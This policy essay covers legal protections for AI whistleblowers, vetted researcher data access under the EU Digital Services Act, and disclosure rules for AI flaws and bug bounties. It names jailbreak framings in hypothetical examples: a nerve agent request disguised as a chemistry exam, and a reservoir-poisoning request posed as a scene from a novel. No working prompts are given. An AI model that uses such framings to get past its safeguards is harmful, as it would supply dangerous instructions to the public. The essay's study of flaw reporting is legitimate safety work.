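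An employee who sues need only show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in what happened to her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. She can also ask a judge to halt the retaliation while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether refusing would discourage her colleagues from speaking up. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53, so the threat of a lawsuit probably matters more.

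Employees outside the covered group can still rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of any legal violation. SB 53 made it unlawful for large developers to publish materially misleading safety statements, so the older law protects an employee who tells the attorney general that her company published one. But it does not protect her for reporting a danger that breaks no rule.

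Contractors don't qualify under either law. Early drafts of SB 53 included them. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that late amendments narrowed the protection and that the bill's sponsor later could not recall key details of the changes. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the removal of contractors in a single line. The change matters because AI companies often hire contractors for red teaming, which means testing a model as an adversary would. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report for the governor preceded the law, had recommended both clear whistleblower protections and safe harbors for outside evaluators. The legislature enacted limited whistleblower protections without the safe harbors.

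### The federal bill and the EU AI Act

No US federal whistleblower law specifically covers AI workers. Pressure for one grew in 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a "right to warn." According to LawAI, they argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

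The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill part of that gap. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors who report something that they reasonably believe to be one of the following:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology
- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security

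Workers could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or managers. A worker who won her case would get her job back and twice her lost pay. No contract could make her give up these rights or take the dispute to private arbitration first.

The bill doesn't set a minimum number of deaths, so it covers many dangers that SB 53 leaves out. But a worker would apparently have to show that the company's response was inadequate, or that she reasonably believed it was. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that a company could point to any response, however cosmetic, and argue that she had no protection. They want Congress to delete the wording about the company's response. They also note that the bill doesn't cover violations of state AI laws, including SB 53, or protect disclosure to the public.

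Congress has not passed the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the amendment as the best chance for these protections to pass, and says that a separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections. *The Future of AI Regulation*, Smulison's article for the National Whistleblower Center, describes the original Senate and House bills as still pending. The center campaigns for the bill, and Koch heads a nonprofit, the AI Whistleblower Initiative.

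The EU has moved faster because it could extend a law it already had. Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of its AI Act has applied the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the act. Before then, workers who reported an infringement were protected only if it also broke a law already on the directive's list, such as the rules on product safety or personal data. Article 87 covers breaches of the act's duties to assess and reduce the serious risks of the most powerful models. It doesn't cover a danger that breaks no rule, so in this respect it is narrower than SB 53 and the American bill.

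There is little evidence yet of how much people use these channels. The European AI Office, which oversees the largest models, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. California's law requires the attorney general to publish an anonymized yearly summary of whistleblower reports, with the first due in 2027.

A dispute from January 2026 suggests how hard such cases may be. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, a concern about child safety would rarely meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk.

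### The same finding from four people

Suppose a model gives accurate instructions for making a nerve agent whenever the request looks like a chemistry exam, but the company's published safety report says the model refuses all such requests. Four people discover this separately and send the same transcript to the authorities.

| Who reports it | SB 53 and California's older law | Federal bill, if Congress passes it | EU directive and AI Act, for someone working in the EU |
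|---|---|---|---|
| An employee on the company's safety team | Protection | Protection | Protection, if the facts suggest a breach of the act |
| A freelance tester whom the company pays | None, unless a court treats her as an employee | Protection | Same as the employee |
| A researcher at an outside evaluation group with an unpaid testing agreement | None against the AI company | Probably none against the AI company | Possible, if her group counts as a contractor or supplier |
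| A subscriber with no connection to the company | None | None | None, because she did not learn of it through work |

In California, the employee can disclose the danger itself or disclose that the safety report is misleading. To disclose the danger, she needs reasonable cause to think that the instructions are not already public, because SB 53 excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. The second option is easier because she only has to compare two documents, and nobody needs to estimate how many people might die.

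The paid freelancer may have run the test that exposed the problem and may understand it better than the employee does, but under California law the company could still end her contract the next day. If the law covers the evaluation group, the group can't punish its researcher for speaking up, but it has no reason to. The AI company does have a reason, and it could refuse to let her group test its next model. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone, paid or unpaid, who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

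In 2002, after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, Congress passed a law protecting employees of publicly traded companies who reported fraud. Officials read the word "employee" so narrowly that they dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker's formal employer was a private subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010 to include subsidiaries.

No such amendment would help the subscriber, who has no job or contract for a whistleblower law to protect. She can send her transcript to the attorney general, who can check it as easily as the employee's, but the company can close her account for breaking its terms. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms can be fair grounds for cutting someone off. They object that the bills leave out red-teamers and academics whom no company pays, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC),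 the American financial regulator, has long rewarded outsiders for tips. The comparison is only partly relevant, because a reward gives an outsider a reason to report but doesn't stop a company from cutting off her access.

### False, tactical and mass reports

A rule that ignores motive leaves some room for abuse. The simplest abuse is knowingly making a false report, which a belief test excludes by definition and many countries also punish. The EU directive requires penalties for knowingly false reports but lets national governments set the amounts. Spain fines individuals between €30,001 and €300,000, while Poland allows up to two years in prison. In the United States, knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency can lead to up to five years in prison.

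These penalties can also frighten honest people, who may not trust a prosecutor to tell a lie from a mistake, so the word "knowingly" is important. An employee who overstates a risk because she misunderstood an experiment may lose her protection if she was careless, but she should not be fined.

An employee who expects to lose her job and reports a real problem to make dismissal more difficult is a harder case. Her report counts under a belief test, and probably should, because her motive doesn't make the problem any less dangerous. The employer can still defend itself on causation by showing that it would have dismissed her without the report. Suppose a manager documents an engineer's poor work in March and starts dismissal proceedings in April, and the engineer files her first safety report in May. The company can use the dated records as evidence. If it first complained about her work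 in June, a court has good reason to be suspicious.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to presume retaliation whenever an employer acts against someone within 90 days of their report, unless the employer proves otherwise. That would help honest employees whose managers don't write down their reasons, but it would also give someone who expects to be fired a stronger incentive to file a report. This drawback seems acceptable as long as employers can rebut the presumption with records from before the report.

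A person can file tips in bulk without lying or having a job. According to the SEC's annual whistleblower report for 2024, two people sent more than 14,000 of the 24,980 tips counted. The SEC can permanently bar someone from seeking rewards after three frivolous applications, but that deters only people who want the money.

AI makes it easy to produce thousands of plausible reports, as companies that receive machine-written bug reports have already found. SB 53 limits this somewhat by entitling only covered employees to use the internal channel. But the channel is anonymous, which makes eligibility hard to check, and the company must provide monthly updates on each report. A company could give every eligible employee a login that confirms her status without revealing her name, and limit how many reports she can file each week. Employees would have to trust that the login hides their names,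 and those with the most to report may be especially reluctant to.

### How the reporter got the information

A reasonable-belief test works best when the recipient can check the claim. If an employee reports that a model failed a weapons test and that her company published a passing score, an investigator can demand the test records and see whether she was right, so her motive is almost irrelevant. The reasonable-belief test is less useful for forecasts. Two competent researchers can look at the same experiments and disagree about whether next year's model will escape its developer's control, and a judge has little basis for calling either unreasonable.

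Whistleblower laws use separate rules, if any, to judge how someone obtained her information. The EU directive excuses a worker for acquiring the information she reports unless acquiring it was itself a crime. She can copy documents she was entitled to read, even if her contract forbids copying, but she can't break into a colleague's account to get documents. The American bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting. Without limits like these, a spy inside an AI company could steal its model weights, report one real safety problem, and claim that the report excused the theft.

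In the British case *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a technology teacher suspected that his school's new computer network was insecure, broke into it to prove it, and told the headmaster what he had done. The school gave him a warning and he resigned, claiming that it had punished him for whistleblowing. The Court of Appeal ruled against him. Whistleblower law protected his disclosure, but the school had disciplined him for the break-in, and his belief that the network was insecure did not make the break-in part of the disclosure.

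An AI company could use the same argument against an engineer who jailbroke its model without permission and reported the result. It could say it fired her for the unauthorized test and would have done so even if she had not reported the result. Under SB 53, the company would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, which would be difficult if other employees had run similar tests and kept their jobs.

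## Vetted researchers under the EU Digital Services Act

Whistleblower laws help people who already have inside knowledge of a company. Outsiders who want to see a company's internal records have usually had to ask the company, which can refuse or change its mind. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give data to researchers whom a public regulator has vetted. The vetting is demanding and relies heavily on status. By mid-September 2026, more than ten months after applications opened, regulators had apparently approved nobody.

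### Two failures of voluntary access

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, offered Facebook users a personality test through an app labeled as a research tool. About 270,000 people installed it. At the time, Facebook allowed apps to collect information about users' friends, so the app gathered data on as many as 87 million people. Kogan's private company passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked for political campaigns.

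Kogan's academic post made the project look harmless, and Facebook did little to check it. Kogan said he had changed the app's terms to allow commercial use, and Facebook's chief technology officer later told British members of Parliament that the company had not read all of the terms. A Cambridge ethics committee refused in 2015 to let Kogan use the data for academic research, but it had no power over his company. Facebook learned of the transfer from journalists that December and asked the recipients to certify that they had deleted the data, but it did not tell the affected users until 2018.

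Facebook made the opposite mistake with Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University, who studied political advertising. Volunteers installed the researchers' browser extension, which copied the ads Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanations of why they had seen each one. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to its advertising archive. It said the extension threatened users' privacy and cited the settlement it had reached with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, after the Cambridge Analytica affair. An official at the agency replied that the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for "good-faith research in the public interest." Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect information about users' friends.

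Facebook had been too trusting of Kogan and too suspicious of Edelson and McCoy, and both decisions suited its business. It was trying to attract app developers when it gave Kogan access, whereas Edelson and McCoy had been publishing evidence that it failed to label political ads. A better system needed stricter checks on researchers, carried out by someone other than the platform.

### The conditions for vetted status

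The Act's strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess their "systemic risks," which, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, include illegal content and harm to human rights, elections, public security, public health and children. Article 40 lets outsiders test those assessments against the company's own data. An applicant must show that:

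- she belongs to a research organization
- she is independent of commercial interests
- her application discloses who funds the research
- she can keep the data secure and confidential
- the data and the period she asks for are necessary and proportionate
- the research will help people understand systemic risks in the EU or judge what the platform does about them
- she will publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time, as far as users' privacy allows

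The Act uses the definition of a research organization in EU copyright law, which covers universities and other bodies whose main goal is scientific research, provided that they are nonprofit, reinvest all their profits in research or serve a public-interest mission that a member state recognizes. A company with decisive influence over the organization must not get preferential access to the results. According to the Act's preamble, civil society groups can qualify if they do scientific research to support a public-interest mission.

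Approval covers a single research project. The Irish statute that governs vetting, the *Broadcasting Act 2009* (Law Reform Commission, updated text), provides for the regulator to designate someone as a vetted researcher for the research described in her application. Anyone who wants to compare several platforms must apply separately for each, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns's (2026) notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

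### From application to data

A researcher can apply to the regulator in her own country or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* explains that her local regulator only makes an initial assessment, and that the platform's home regulator decides. The home regulator is usually Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services when it published *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

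If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, but only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that handing the data over would seriously weaken its security or expose confidential information, especially trade secrets. It cannot object merely because it expects the findings to embarrass it. A platform that asks for changes must propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator has 15 days to decide.

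The platform has other ways to resist. The Irish law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* lists mediation among the later steps, and notes that a platform that thinks the researcher is entitled to no data may need to challenge the request under Irish broadcasting law, within tight deadlines. The regulator had not issued a request when the firm wrote, so no such challenge can have gone far by then.

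The regulator can also end a researcher's access if an investigation finds that she no longer meets the conditions. A tip from a third party, including the platform, can prompt the investigation, but the regulator must let her respond before ending her access. Edelson and McCoy had no such chance to respond before Facebook closed their accounts.

The Act left many practical details to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect on October 29, 2025. This delegated act gives the deciding regulator 80 working days to rule on a complete application. It also set up an online portal for applications and requires platforms to publish catalogs of the data researchers can request. According to HAKOM's *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a guide from the Croatian regulator, platforms must also document the data, for instance by explaining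 its structure and logging changes. They can provide the data through a programming interface or in a secure processing environment, where researchers can analyze it but not take it away.

The delegated act's examples of what researchers might request go well beyond public posts to include records of what individual users saw, data on content moderation, and results of experiments in which a platform shows two versions of a feature to different users. Researchers still have to know that such records exist. Bruns reports that the catalogs are so far "underdeveloped and highly superficial," so applicants often have to guess which records exist while also proving that they need precisely what they ask for.

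### A refusal from Dublin

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) gives the best official figure for demand. Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, mostly for data from social media platforms. Many concerned illegal content, advertising or AI features. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that a Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access. On September 16, Bruns wrote that regulators had still not approved any applications.

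One account from that month appears to conflict with this. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says that AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, was already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above search results. But AlgorithmWatch describes only a request for access, which it made in the first week of the new rules to find out how many people still visit websites after a search instead of stopping at the summary.

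*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a refused application. Catalina Goanta and Adriana Iamnitchi's team, two computer scientists and a lawyer from two Dutch universities, wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Commission was already investigating TikTok over election risks, and two of the team had taken part in a pilot of the access procedure. The team applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator refused them on February 19, 2026. Their application failed on five of seven counts: vetted status, commercial independence, security, the justification for the data and time frame, and plans for publishing results without exposing personal data.

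Goanta and Iamnitchi worked full time at universities but failed to prove their status because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch administrative law to govern the case, but the Dutch assessment was not binding and Irish law applied. They blame themselves for much of this. They had prepared the application like a grant proposal, and they now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

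Their advice is sensible, but an authority that refuses two full-time academics for using the wrong language has learned little about their honesty. Some of its other objections may have been sound, since the team wanted reported content and internal moderation guidelines, and a leak could have harmed people. The regulators were also new to the work and had not yet published most of their guidance when the team applied. Even so, a procedure that takes four months and requires help from a university's legal office favors large institutions over small ones, whatever their intentions.

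Court challenges have so far not overturned researchers' right to data. Peers reports that Amazon and Zalando lost challenges to their designation as very large platforms, the status that makes them subject to Article 40, and that both have appealed. In Amazon's case, the EU's General Court accepted that giving researchers data intrudes on a company's confidentiality but found the safeguards adequate. The EU's courts have not yet settled whether researchers can sue a platform directly for breaching the Act. If they can't, they depend on regulators to enforce their right.

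### Public data and the decision against X

Article 40 has a lighter rule for data that anyone can see on a platform, such as public posts and their view counts. According to *Researchers’ access to data*, a guide from the Romanian regulator ANCOM, researchers must still be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only what they need. They need not belong to a research organization, and the rule expressly includes people at nonprofit groups. No regulator vets them, so they apply directly to the platform.

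The lighter rule therefore brings back part of the old problem, because a platform again judges people who may criticize it. Bruns notes that platforms disagree about which data counts as public, run very different application procedures and do not always answer researchers.

On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the Act. One of the three breaches was X's failure to give researchers access to public data, and the others concerned misleading blue checkmarks and a poor advertising archive. Pingen (2025), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, reports that X's terms of service forbade researchers to collect public information independently, for example by scraping (copying web pages with a program). X also hindered researchers who applied for access, according to the European Audiovisual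 Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

The decision matters beyond social media because the Commission treated a company's terms of service as a possible breach of the law. In the American disputes over AI testing, the company usually accuses the tester of breaking its terms.

The remedy has been slow. The Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023 and accepted the company's plan to comply on July 16, 2026, according to *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (EUbusiness, 2026). The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore says X has six months to carry out the plan, which includes free data for researchers. By then, researchers may have waited more than three years since the investigation began. The case has also become political. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under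 Article 40*, describe how Republicans on a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives published the text of the decision in January and presented it as proof of secret censorship.

### Who could pass and who could not

| Condition | How a front organization could meet it | Honest people it may exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Research affiliation | Found a nonprofit institute or recruit a professor | Freelancers, hobbyists and most journalists |
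| Commercial independence | Take its money from a government or a political donor | Researchers employed by companies |
| Funding disclosure | Name a foundation but not the people behind it | Groups whose donors fear reprisals |
| Data security | Buy certified systems | Small groups without security staff |
| Necessity | Write a plausible research plan, perhaps with AI | People who don't yet know what the platform holds |
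| Free publication | Publish a dull paper and use the data privately | Researchers whose findings are too sensitive to publish |

Kogan held a post at a famous university, so he would have met the affiliation condition, which looks the most reassuring. His company's deal with a political consultancy should have disqualified him for lack of commercial independence, but only if he had disclosed it or the regulator had found it. If he had lied about the deal, the false statement would at least have been on record and given the regulator a reason to end his access. He would also have struggled to show that he needed the data of 87 million people to study personality.

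If Facebook had kept the data in a secure processing environment, Kogan's honesty would have mattered much less, because he could not easily have passed the raw records to anyone. This is the strongest protection in the system, and it works whether or not the researcher is honest. It causes honest researchers some inconvenience and makes their results harder for others to check. It also keeps an impostor from getting most of what he came for, though he could still leave with conclusions, such as which messages persuade anxious voters.

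The independence condition covers commercial interests but doesn't mention political ones, so a foreign intelligence service could in principle work through a state university. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* points out that researchers anywhere in the world can qualify. Funding disclosure may reveal the connection, and a regulator could refuse an application if it doubted that the data would stay confidential, particularly as EU privacy law restricts sending personal data abroad. But neither condition directly addresses whether a government controls the applicant.

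Researchers outside the EU can request data, but only to study risks in the EU. A political scientist in Nairobi can ask for data on how TikTok affected voters in Romania but not on how it affected voters in Kenya. That limit makes sense for a European law, though Kenya's elections may need the scrutiny more.

Journalists have the least certain position. A reporter without a research post cannot become a vetted researcher, however careful her work. She might use the lighter rule for public data if she can present her investigation as research, but a platform could argue that a reporter for a for-profit newspaper is not independent of commercial interests. A newspaper could work with a university, as long as only the vetted team handles the data. Shield laws would not help her get the data, because they protect a reporter's sources and do not give her a right to obtain information.

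### ChatGPT joins the list

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot subject to the Act's strictest rules. The service has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Act has no category for chatbots, but ChatGPT can search the web, and Vermeulen and Lemoine put the number of EU users of that function at 159.1 million.

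From January, vetted researchers will be able to seek OpenAI's internal data through a regulator. They could ask how ChatGPT chooses the news sites it cites, whether a change to the model altered those choices, or how often its answers sent readers to the original article. OpenAI must also assess its own risks, pay for independent audits and publish an archive of the ads it shows in Europe, which would give researchers material to compare with the internal data.

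How much of ChatGPT this covers is unsettled. Many conversations never involve a web search, and the Commission calls the product a "hybrid service." Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as one of the search engine's "related systems," whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If regulators agree, researchers could study how the chatbot talks to suicidal teenagers. Otherwise, OpenAI may argue that they can only have data on answers that used web search.

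The lighter rule may give researchers less data from a chatbot than from a social network such as X, which has millions of public posts, because most of what ChatGPT writes is seen only by the user who prompted it. Researchers could probably collect pages that OpenAI or its users have made public, but the rule rightly excludes private conversations.

### Access to records without permission to test

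Article 40 entitles vetted researchers to data that a company already has, but not to run adversarial tests, which create new data. Suppose a vetted researcher suspects that ChatGPT will explain how to poison a reservoir if the request is written as a scene from a novel. She could ask for the results of OpenAI's own tests of such requests, or for the number of times its filters have flagged them. She could not use Article 40 to demand a version of the model without safeguards, or a promise that OpenAI would not close her account for trying the prompt herself.

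The records can't replace the test, because if no user has tried the novel trick and OpenAI never thought of it, OpenAI has no record of it to hand over. OpenAI could also reasonably object to releasing a collection of successful jailbreaks, since a leak would help attackers, and propose counts by category instead. With only counts, the researcher couldn't check whether the safeguards still fail.

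Internal usage records, however, could show whether a failure happens once a year or a thousand times a day, while a jailbreak test proves only that it is possible. Such records could help settle OpenAI's argument with *The New York Times* over how often ordinary users see copied articles.

Testers can draw a limited analogy to the X decision. A researcher who asks ChatGPT ordinary questions about an election and records its sources could say that a ban on automated collection obstructs research as X's ban on scraping did. OpenAI would reply that an answer to her private prompt is not public data. Her argument would be even weaker for a jailbreak, because she would be defeating a safeguard instead of copying what any visitor can see. Article 40 also does not expressly stop a company from closing a researcher's account for breaking its other rules, so the New York University team could face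 a similar dispute today over tests of a chatbot.

Timing is another obstacle. A regulator may take four months to approve a request, and the platform can then ask for changes. By then, the company may have replaced the model. That delay is tolerable for a study of how ChatGPT affects news sites over several years, but a tester who has just found a dangerous behavior needs to know within days whether she may continue.

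Article 92 of the EU's AI Act provides for adversarial testing by letting the Commission evaluate the most powerful models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also demand access to the model. The experts work on the Commission's behalf, and outsiders have no right to apply for access to run their own tests. They still depend on the AI companies' access programs, which are voluntary, as Facebook's were.

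## Disclosure deadlines and bug bounties

Article 40 can give a researcher access to records, but it does not cover what she should do with a flaw she finds by testing a system herself. In computer security, researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, agreeing to stay silent for a fixed time while the vendor repairs the flaw. The vendor can protect its users before criminals learn of the problem, and the researcher can eventually publish, often with credit and sometimes with a bounty. Either side can break the agreement, and AI has made it harder to keep because many flaws in models have no complete repair and some vendors receive more reports, many now machine-assisted, than they can handle.

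### Who sets the deadline

For more than a decade, Google's security researchers let vendors decide when to make a flaw public. Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding flaws in widely used products, reports that many fixes took over six months and some never came. A vendor had little reason to hurry if it believed nobody else knew about the flaw. Project Zero now gives vendors 90 days and then publishes the details, whether or not a fix exists.

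In 2000, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and vendors work together, chose a shorter period of 45 days. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes this limit as a balance between the public's need to know and the vendor's need for time. Government Technology reported at the time that the center would still not publish exploits, or code that shows how to use a flaw. Small firms can be stricter. RCE Security's *Disclosure Policy* gives vendors two weeks to answer because, in the firm's experience, 95% of vendors that stay silent that long never reply.

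| Who publishes | Normal deadline | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days after the first report, with or without a fix | Attacks already under way, an unusually serious or trivial threat, or a fix that requires changing a technical standard |
| Project Zero | 90 days, or 30 days after a fix that arrives in time | Up to 14 more days if the vendor commits to a fix within them; only 7 days in total if attackers are already using the flaw |
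| RCE Security | 14 days if the vendor doesn't reply | Up to 45 days if the vendor replies and gives good reasons |

Project Zero waits 30 days after a fix before publishing the details of a flaw, so that users have time to install the patch. It waits no longer than that because attackers study each patch to work out what it repairs, so keeping the details secret soon stops protecting users.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of publicly naming the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details (Willis, 2025). Willis was mainly concerned about supply chains, where a chip maker may finish a repair that phone makers are slow to pass on to their customers. Phone makers can learn from the notice that a repair is coming. The notice also makes it harder for a vendor to pretend that it never received a report. The trial was still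 running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed several flaws that the team had reported to Apple on October 30.

### Do deadlines speed up repairs?

Of the 2,131 flaws that Project Zero had counted under its 90-day policy by July 2025, vendors fixed 95.5% before the team published them. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Between February 2015, when the team began offering a 14-day extension, and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 flaws within 90 days and another 238 in the next 14 days. About one in eight of these fixes came in the extra two weeks, which suggests that vendors work to the deadline.

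These figures come from the team that designed the policy, and they don't show how quickly vendors would have fixed the same flaws without it. Google Project Zero also accepts that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that carried no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that less famous researchers reported. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI, offers some outside support, citing a 2010 analysis by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang as evidence that disclosure by outsiders greatly accelerated patches. The case for deadlines in ordinary software is fairly strong, especially since the earlier policy of patience had such poor results.

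### Why a jailbreak strains the bargain

Suppose a researcher finds a passage of text that gets four companies' chatbots to explain how to make a nerve agent. One company blocks the passage within a week, another calls it a known limitation that it won't fix, and the other two don't answer. If she applied Project Zero's rules to each company separately, she could publish as soon as the second one refused, because the team treats a flaw that a vendor won't fix as an ordinary bug that needn't be kept secret. Publishing would give the passage to everyone who uses any of the four chatbots. Even the company that blocked it might still be vulnerable, since a few changes of wording could get around the block.

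Project Zero argues that publishing an unpatched flaw rarely helps attackers, because most of its reports describe only one part of an attack, and building the rest takes skill and time. This argument is reasonable for software but poor for jailbreaks, which anybody can copy and paste.

Some findings may be illegal even to document. If an image model produces sexual images of children, a researcher may commit a crime by keeping the images as proof or sending them to the company. It can also be hard to tell whether a company has fixed a flaw, because a model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. When the model runs on the company's servers, users may not notice that a new version has replaced the one the researcher tested.

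A researcher may not know whom to tell about a flaw. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by AI companies, security bodies and incident databases. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. Many AI researchers didn't know the channels existed, and people often posted jailbreaks on social media instead. They also found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may share the flaw. Failing to report to the right place is therefore weak evidence of bad faith.

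### What FLARE-AI built and tested

FLARE-AI is an open-source reporting system meant to replace many forms with one. It builds on the paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) and accepts reports of any flaw. Flaws include any behavior that lets a system violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Discrimination therefore counts, although the American, Belgian and Portuguese protections for security research don't cover it.

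A reporter first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system stops the report and directs her to the proper authorities. Otherwise she must fill in six fields and can complete up to 30. The system then produces a standard file that other organizations' software can read. She can just download the file, or send it in one step to the developers, security agencies and databases she selects. By default the system keeps no copy, so attackers have no central store of unrepaired flaws to steal.

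The design also allows for staged release. The reporter can state whether, when and where she plans to publish. Developers receive the full technical details, while incident databases receive only public information. In the nerve agent case, all four companies could get the text of the jailbreak, and the public could learn that it existed and which models it affected. Outsiders would have to take the finding partly on trust, but a coordinator such as CERT/CC could reproduce and vouch for it.

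Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some were security researchers who used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found. They ran into ambiguous terms, had no way to answer "unknown" and could not explain the files they uploaded. The team fixed these problems. This was a useful test of the form, but it didn't measure whether the form leads people to report more flaws or companies to fix them sooner. The team leaves those questions to future work.

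Wider sharing has drawbacks. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties because, in its experience, sharing under a promise of secrecy led to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. This objection is weaker for a jailbreak that works on every major model, since each developer has something to fix. A bigger worry is that a system for warning a dozen companies at once also makes it easy to send them all a worthless report. Researchers the team consulted warned about floods of near-identical submissions and suggested software to detect reports with the same meaning.

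### How Uber recorded a theft as research

Bounties involve money, which gives both sides more reason to misdescribe what happened. In October 2016, two hackers got into Uber's private account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. They used login keys they found there to download the names and driver's license numbers of about 600,000 people. The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* says they also took personal details of 57 million customers. The hackers later pleaded guilty to extorting Uber.

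The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over a similar breach in 2014, and Joseph Sullivan, the company's security chief, had testified to it. He and his staff did not tell the agency about the new breach. According to *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), the federal appeals court's opinion in his case, they tracked down the hackers and pressed them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement described the break-in as research under Uber's bug bounty program and did not mention that the hackers had downloaded data. The hackers received $100,000 and promised to delete the data.

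A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing justice and of misprision (concealing a felony), and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to three years' probation. On appeal he argued that Uber had authorized the hackers' access through the agreement, so there was no longer a felony to conceal. The appeals court rejected this in March 2025, holding that permission counts only if a person has it at the moment of access. It refused to rehear the case that November, and the Supreme Court declined to review the conviction in June 2026 (MLex, *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction*, 2026).

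The ruling also protects honest researchers. McKeown reasoned that if a company could grant permission afterwards, it could also withdraw it afterwards and make a lawful test a crime. Retroactive permission would also let thieves copy data first and bargain for immunity later. The court did not decide whether a bounty program can authorize access in advance, so a cautious researcher would save a copy of the program's terms the day she starts testing.

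During the appeal, one of the judges asked when a bug bounty becomes hush money, according to Courthouse News. That depends on whether the company was free to refuse to pay, as with the seized cryptocurrency. The receipt for the bounty is poor evidence of good faith, because the hackers and the company both had reasons to describe the theft as research.

### When the vendor acts in bad faith

A company can also buy silence from honest researchers. Suppose an AI company offers $5,000 for a jailbreak on condition that the finder publishes only with its written consent. If the company then ignores the flaw, her silence protects its reputation and leaves its users exposed. CERT/CC advises people to consider the legal effects of a non-disclosure agreement before they report a flaw. A fairer contract would end her duty of silence on a fixed date, with a narrow exception for details that would help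 someone cause serious harm.

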